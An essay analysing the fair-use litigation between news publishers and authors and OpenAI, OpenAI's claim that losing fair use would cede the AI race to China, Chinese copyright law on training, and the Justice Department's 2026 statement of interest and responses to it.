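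OpenAI relies on it heavily. *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), its 4 September brief against the news publishers, contains the evidence that Lehane's submission lacked.

An expert hired by OpenAI searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for text from the publishers' articles and found 24 cases of verbatim copying. The publishers' own experts found even lower rates. OpenAI says over a billion people use its models each week. If each had one conversation, a rate of 24 in 20 million would mean about 1,200 copied passages a week. These would probably be short, since the longest passage from these searches cited in the brief had 43 words.

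Experts for three of the publisher groups also tried to force the models to reproduce articles, using over 250 million prompts and models that the public cannot access. According to OpenAI, they extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each one. These percentages are low. By comparison, Google's opponents extracted 16% of a book in the earlier case. But even 1% of the 10.8 million articles at stake would be more than 100,000 articles.

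On the second factor, OpenAI has an easier case with news than Meta had with novels. Some of the works at issue, such as a list of sports results from 1941 and a report of snow totals in Colorado, are hardly creative.

OpenAI also denies that ChatGPT has harmed the publishers' business. Avi Goldfarb, an economist it hired, analysed individual users' browsing and found that people who started using ChatGPT did not visit the publishers' sites any less. OpenAI says the publishers criticised this analysis but produced none of their own. It also points out that The New York Times now has a record number of subscribers, and that two-thirds of the Times articles in the case date from before 1981.

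The record subscriptions are weak evidence, since the Times might have grown faster without ChatGPT. Goldfarb's study is better evidence, but it covers website visits and can't show whether publishers lost licence fees. Outsiders also can't easily check it. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) notes that the public versions of the filings black out many of the traffic figures and revenue comparisons.

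The Times disputes that training is transformative. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports the newspaper's argument that the Californian cases don't apply, because the plaintiffs there failed to show that AI output competed with their work. The publishers' experts say that ChatGPT replaces news because it satisfies people's demand for information. OpenAI answers that copyright doesn't protect information. If somebody cancels a subscription because ChatGPT told them the facts, the publisher has lost money but has no claim under copyright law. The Google Books decision supports OpenAI here, but Google's snippets often led people to a book, while a chatbot's answer may leave them with no reason to open the article.

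Licensing deals could weaken OpenAI's fair use defence more in New York than they weakened the companies' defences in California. In 1994 the Second Circuit held that Texaco's researchers' photocopying of journal articles was not fair use, partly because the company could have bought a licence through a clearing house. In 2006 the same court held that copyright owners can't claim lost licensing fees for transformative uses. Stein's view of whether training is transformative, under the first factor, may therefore decide whether the deals count as evidence of market harm under the fourth. The Texaco ruling also gives AI companies a legal reason to describe their deals as payments for access or display rather than training, because every deal for training is evidence of a licensing market.

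The authors put more weight on piracy in their case. The Authors Guild (2026) and its co-plaintiffs asked Stein to rule that OpenAI and Microsoft pirated books, copied them for training and traded them with each other "as currency". In their supporting brief, they also argue that OpenAI deprived them of income from an existing licensing market and that AI threatens to displace human-written books wholesale (Authors Guild, 2026). The latter is the dilution argument that the authors suing Meta had neglected.

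OpenAI says that at most 0.00007% of ChatGPT conversations reproduced text from books by the authors suing it, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026). OpenAI also compares ChatGPT's summaries of the books to summaries available free online. Its argument about facts is weaker for summaries of novels, because the author invented the events.

The news publishers are suing over ChatGPT's browsing feature as well as training. The feature fetches web pages to answer questions. OpenAI argues that browsing only extracts facts, and that publishers who knew how to block its crawler but didn't had implicitly given permission. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. Rijo reports that the foundation thinks training is probably fair use, but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably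 isn't. This distinction is sensible because an answer based on a page ChatGPT has just fetched is much more likely to replace a visit to that page. It also means that OpenAI could win on training and still owe publishers a lot of money.

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI published excerpts from 20 of the outside briefs under the title "Fair use benefits everyone". The groups that filed them included library associations, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, several law professors and Khosla Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI. The company accused the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday". It did not mention Wikimedia's brief or any on the publishers' side. A week later, Stein accepted 56 briefs in total.

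The publishers had filed their opposition earlier that month. According to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*, they told Stein that the technology companies imagine a world where they can freely copy entire articles. In late November, OpenAI's running list of developments in the case still showed no decision on fair use.

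## OpenAI's claim that losing fair use would hand the AI race to China

Judge Stein has to decide whether OpenAI's training was lawful. In its 2025 submission, OpenAI also told the White House what it thought would follow if American companies lost fair use: the United States would lose the AI race to China. Google's paragraph on copyright contains no such claim. Lehane's argument has four steps:

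1. America's lead in AI is small and shrinking. Lehane's evidence is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January.
2. Chinese developers will have "unfettered access to data", including copyrighted data.
3. Without fair use, American companies will not have that access.
4. Access to data decides who wins. Lehane says only that more data will improve China's models, but his conclusion needs this stronger claim.

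If all this is true, "the race for AI is effectively over".

Lehane also lists "copyright arbitrage" among China's strategic advantages, which here means benefiting from differences between legal systems. American and European developers have to worry about lawsuits and opt-outs, while Chinese developers can train on the same books and articles without those worries. Lehane blames both the EU's opt-outs and countries, "like the US", that do not clearly protect training by statute. That is hard to reconcile with his description of fair use six pages later as balanced and predictable.

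Two of OpenAI's four requests to the government were about other countries. It asked the government to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their copyright rules on American companies, and to find out whether other countries were restricting those companies' access to data. The other two requests were to open up more government data and to weigh in on domestic policy debates and lawsuits.

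Lehane says government data would be particularly important if new copyright rules cut off other training data. So he seems to have expected American developers to carry on without fair use, even though he also said the race would then be over.

The White House has limited power over foreign rules. Constantin (2026), in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, points out that the EU's AI Act applies its copyright duties to any company that sells a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. American fair use doesn't exempt OpenAI from those duties, but a Chinese company that sells models there has them too, which reduces the advantage of training in a country with looser copyright rules.

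### Training under Chinese law

Chinese copyright law does not give AI developers unfettered access to copyrighted works. It has no exception for text and data mining, which makes training legally riskier, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026). Chinese courts have shown some leniency, though. In December 2024, ten weeks before OpenAI's submission, an appeals court in Hangzhou decided a case about an AI platform whose users had uploaded pictures of an animated character to train an image generator. The court reasoned that AI development inevitably involves other people's copyrighted works, and favoured a more lenient standard for training than for the images a model produces. It still held the platform liable for doing too little to prevent its users' infringement, and awarded the character's owner 30,000 yuan, a tenth of what the owner had sought.

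The law firm CMS calls this the first Chinese judgment that training is fair use. That may overstate the ruling, because the court set a lenient standard rather than a general permission, and the platform's users had supplied the pictures. Few other Chinese judgments deal with training. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* mentions three cases, and in one the Guangzhou Internet Court did not consider training because another company had provided the image generator. In the same guide, the lawyers Ma, Xu and Wu write that training can be fair use if it doesn't spread the original content or replace the work in its market, which is close to the American test.

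In guidance to lower courts on AI disputes, issued on 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court declined to settle whether developers may train on copyrighted works without permission. According to Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, the court acknowledged significant disagreement on the question and wanted more experience with such cases first. The guidance does let courts require a developer that denies infringement to produce evidence about its training data. Chinese developers increasingly claim fair use, as OpenAI does. A leading Chinese scholar has responded that most AI training in the country fails the legal test, according to MLex's *Chinese scholar challenges AI industry's fair-use defense in copyright debate*.

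The law on training is therefore about as unsettled in China as in the United States. OpenAI could still be right about what happens in practice. Sag (2025) predicted in *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, his comments to the White House, that if the Communist Party found copyright law getting in the way of its AI ambitions, the law would change almost instantly and very likely retroactively. This is plausible, and the Hangzhou court openly wanted to promote AI. American developers can't count on Congress to change the law in their favor so quickly.

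### Losing the data or paying for it

Without fair use, American companies could still pay for some copyrighted data, though Lehane writes as though they would lose it. More than 400 actors, musicians and other entertainment figures, including Paul McCartney and Cate Blanchett, made this point in a letter to the White House in March 2025. According to Fox News, they wrote that AI companies only had to negotiate licences, "just as every other industry does", and that access to films, writing and music was "not a matter of national security". They also wrote that arts and entertainment support 2.3 million American jobs, pay $229 billion a year in wages and give the country influence abroad, according to TheWrap's *Ben Stiller, Aubrey Plaza Among More Than 400 Stars Who Urge Trump*.

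The signatories assumed that the law requires licences, which is what the courts have to decide. Three months later, the two Californian judges ruled against the authors on that point. Licences also couldn't cover everything that companies use for training. Sag calculated that The New York Times would need about 158,500 years to print the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama 3, and he called licensing on that scale a fantasy. Without fair use, a company would probably have to pay the larger publishers and do without much of the other material.

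Congress could also make AI companies pay copyright owners without letting the owners refuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and considered OpenAI's legal position defensible, supports such a mandatory licence in *OpenAI #11*. It would be similar to the one for music on the radio. American companies could still use the data but would have to pay for it.

Sag described how companies could avoid even that cost. They could train a model in Japan, Singapore or Israel, where the law is friendlier to AI training, and then offer it to American customers. He thought this would be lawful because a trained model is generally not a copy of the works it learned from. He wanted the AI Action Plan to affirm broad copyright exceptions partly because he feared that a bad ruling would drive AI development offshore. If courts did reject fair use, he thought Congress would have to restore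 it by statute. His argument is a good reason to worry about American jobs and investment, but it weakens OpenAI's claim about China, because the countries that would gain are Japan, Singapore and Israel, and the companies training there could still be American.

### How much data matters

The weakest part of OpenAI's argument is the inference that having less data means losing the race. Mowshowitz called it "patently absurd", arguing that AI progress follows power laws. Each further improvement requires multiplying the resources, so losing some percentage of them has a relatively small effect. Lehane agreed about the mathematics in OpenAI's submission, writing that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". On a logarithmic scale, halving the resources cancels only the gain from the last doubling. Losing nine-tenths of them would cancel more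 than three doublings, a much larger setback. But those resources include computing power as well as data, and a copyright ruling would not affect computing power.

OpenAI itself wants to hold China back by limiting its computing power. In the same submission, Lehane asks the government to keep strict export controls on advanced chips and suggests extending them to more kinds of chips. If the controls work, Chinese laboratories could have access to every book and still lack the chips to train on them at the same scale as American laboratories.

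American companies and officials have also accused Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If they are right, distillation may help explain why the American lead has shrunk. But it would continue whatever American courts decided about fair use, so it gives the courts no reason to rule in OpenAI's favour.

OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' outputs to build competing models, which is awkward for a company that trains on other people's writing without asking. Lehane also complained to the White House that the Chinese Communist Party regards violations of American intellectual property as "a feature, not a flaw", a line that Mowshowitz found "cringy". OpenAI could fairly answer that stealing secret model weights or chip designs, which worried Lehane, is quite different from reading public web pages. But that answer doesn't apply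 to distillation, because a Chinese company that distils ChatGPT is also extracting patterns from text it can get without breaking into any system.

Mowshowitz passed on a defence of OpenAI's rhetoric by another commentator, John Pressman, who argued that the administration had asked how America could stay ahead in AI, so OpenAI gave the kind of answer the administration wanted to hear.

### The AI Action Plan and the proposals to Congress

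The White House's AI Action Plan, released on 23 July 2025, does not address copyright directly, as eWeek noted. Publishers Weekly (2025) found a single mention of intellectual property in the plan's 23 pages, in a passage about security risks to American AI companies. The Association of American Publishers was pleased that the plan did not include the reduction in copyright protection that some technology companies had wanted.

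At the launch that afternoon, President Trump said that running a successful AI programme while paying for every book and article was "not doable", and added, "China's not doing it." According to the transcript in IPI's *President Trump's Comments on Copyright & AI (excerpt)*, he also said that America was leading China "very, very substantially", which differed from what OpenAI had told him. He compared AI training to a person reading a book and learning from it, though he accepted that "you can't copy or plagiarize an article". The comparison leaves out the copies that developers make for training, which are the subject of the lawsuits.

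Trump's remarks appeared to be unscripted, and officials later told Politico that the administration thought courts should decide the question. The same week Trump spoke, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would let people sue companies that trained AI on their works or personal data without explicit consent.

In March 2026, the White House said in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a set of recommendations to Congress, that the administration believed training on copyrighted material was lawful. It acknowledged that others disagreed, supported letting the courts decide, and asked Congress not to do anything that would affect their decision.

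The White House also suggested that Congress consider letting copyright owners negotiate with AI companies as a group. Competing publishers who agree on prices could otherwise break antitrust law. But the White House did not want Congress to say when a developer needs a licence, and publishers have little to bargain with if developers can train without one. Two days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn had published a draft bill that mostly reflected the administration's priorities but differed notably on copyright, according to Alston Privacy.

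### The Justice Department's statement of interest

In a statement of interest filed on 1 September 2026, the Justice Department told Judge Stein that training language models on written works is fair use. A statement of interest gives the government's view in a lawsuit between other parties, and the judge is free to ignore it. Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) described the filing as apparently the government's first intervention in the lawsuits over AI training.

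OpenAI had requested this kind of help almost eighteen months earlier, when it asked the government to weigh in on litigation. The request may not have caused the filing, since by then Trump had made much the same case in public and the White House had said it believed training was lawful.

The U.S. Department of Justice opens its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) by arguing that the country needs AI for national security, including analysing intelligence and choosing battlefield targets. It says that legal rules that make it much harder to develop AI in America therefore help "foreign adversaries who are not so encumbered". The department doesn't name China, and its claim is milder than OpenAI's. In a footnote, it leaves open whether paid licensing would be an existential threat to the American industry, and says only that licensing would "at least hamper innovation" and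 put American companies at a disadvantage.

The department also argues that licence fees would harm domestic competition because perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford them. Most of the money would go to old media companies, which have published the most text. Smaller publications benefit from AI, for instance when they generate an illustration instead of paying a photographer, though this may hurt photographers, who also own copyrights. The concern about start-ups is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to OpenAI or Microsoft, and Congress could protect small developers by tying fees to revenue.

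On the law, the department wants the judge to treat training and output as separate uses. It considers training "extraordinarily transformative" because a newspaper publishes an article to inform readers, while OpenAI copies it to build a model that can do many other things. Its lawyers compare this to Google's 2021 Supreme Court win against Oracle. The Court held that Google could copy some of Oracle's code for its smartphone software because this let programmers apply their existing skills to a new system. If ChatGPT reproduces an article, the department says, a court can deal with that output separately.

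This separation also supports the department's argument against market dilution. The department argues that training cannot replace anything in the market because it shows nothing to the public. It also argues that competition from a chatbot's output that doesn't copy a newspaper's wording is not harm under the fourth factor, because copyright protects an author's expression and not a whole genre. The lawyers call Chhabria's reasoning on dilution "deeply flawed" and say that the Copyright Office's similar view deserves no deference.

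The department illustrates the point with the writer Joan Didion, who typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how the sentences worked. It argues that, by Chhabria's logic, Didion would have owed Hemingway damages for everything she published afterwards. This isn't quite fair to Chhabria, who was asking whether the original copying was lawful, not whether every later work infringes. He was also concerned about the number of competing works that AI makes possible, which is far more than Didion could have written. The department's stronger arguments are that dilution had never decided a fair use case before and that such a large change in copyright law should come from Congress.

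The argument also matters to Google. Albanese (2026) notes in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* that dilution is central to the lawsuits book publishers brought against Google and Meta in 2026.

### Responses to the statement

The New York Times accused the administration of siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies" against American creators. Graham James, a Times spokesperson, told the Associated Press that AI and creators could both thrive if the companies paid fairly (Richer, 2026, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*).

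The Times and four other news publishers then filed a 21-page reply asking Stein to give the statement "no weight at all". PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026) summarises their reasons. The government filed its statement days before the parties submitted their evidence, so it could not have taken that evidence into account. The publishers also said that licences already exist and that the fees are small compared with what AI developers spend. This is a good answer to the claim that fees would cripple OpenAI, but a weaker one for a small company that spends little.

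They also accused the department of ignoring the Copyright Office's report and abandoning the White House's support for licensing. Both complaints are a little overstated. The department discussed the report, but only in a footnote on dilution, and it didn't mention the Office's view on pirated sources. The White House had encouraged voluntary licensing deals, but in the same document it said it believed training was lawful without them.

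Vivek Shah, the chief executive of Ziff Davis, one of the publishers in the case, called the government's argument muddled. The government treats licensing as too cumbersome but takes no position on whether it is feasible. Axios reported Shah's criticism in *Scoop* (Fischer and Flynn, 2026), which also cited sources saying that the filing had surprised the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office, the two agencies that know most about the subject. Both agencies declined to comment, and the Justice Department did not respond. The lack of consultation gives Stein less reason to treat the statement as the considered view of the whole government, though it doesn't make the legal argument wrong.

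Mike Masnick, a supporter of fair use, called the Justice Department's argument about foreign rivals "pretty weak" and unnecessary in Techdirt's *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* (2026). He agreed with the department's legal analysis but thought it had lost credibility with judges by filing bad briefs in other cases. In his view, its best argument was that a ruling against fair use would hurt smaller competitors by entrenching the biggest AI companies.

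Sag also broadly agreed with the statement, but thought it separated training from output too strictly. He imagined a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produced close imitations of them. He wrote that it would be artificial to say those imitations reveal nothing about the copying behind the model. Sag also wished the department had explained why licensing can work for millions of songs but not for billions of web pages. He would be surprised if a court cited national security as a reason for reading the Copyright Act one way or the other, although he thought it might influence judges without their saying so.
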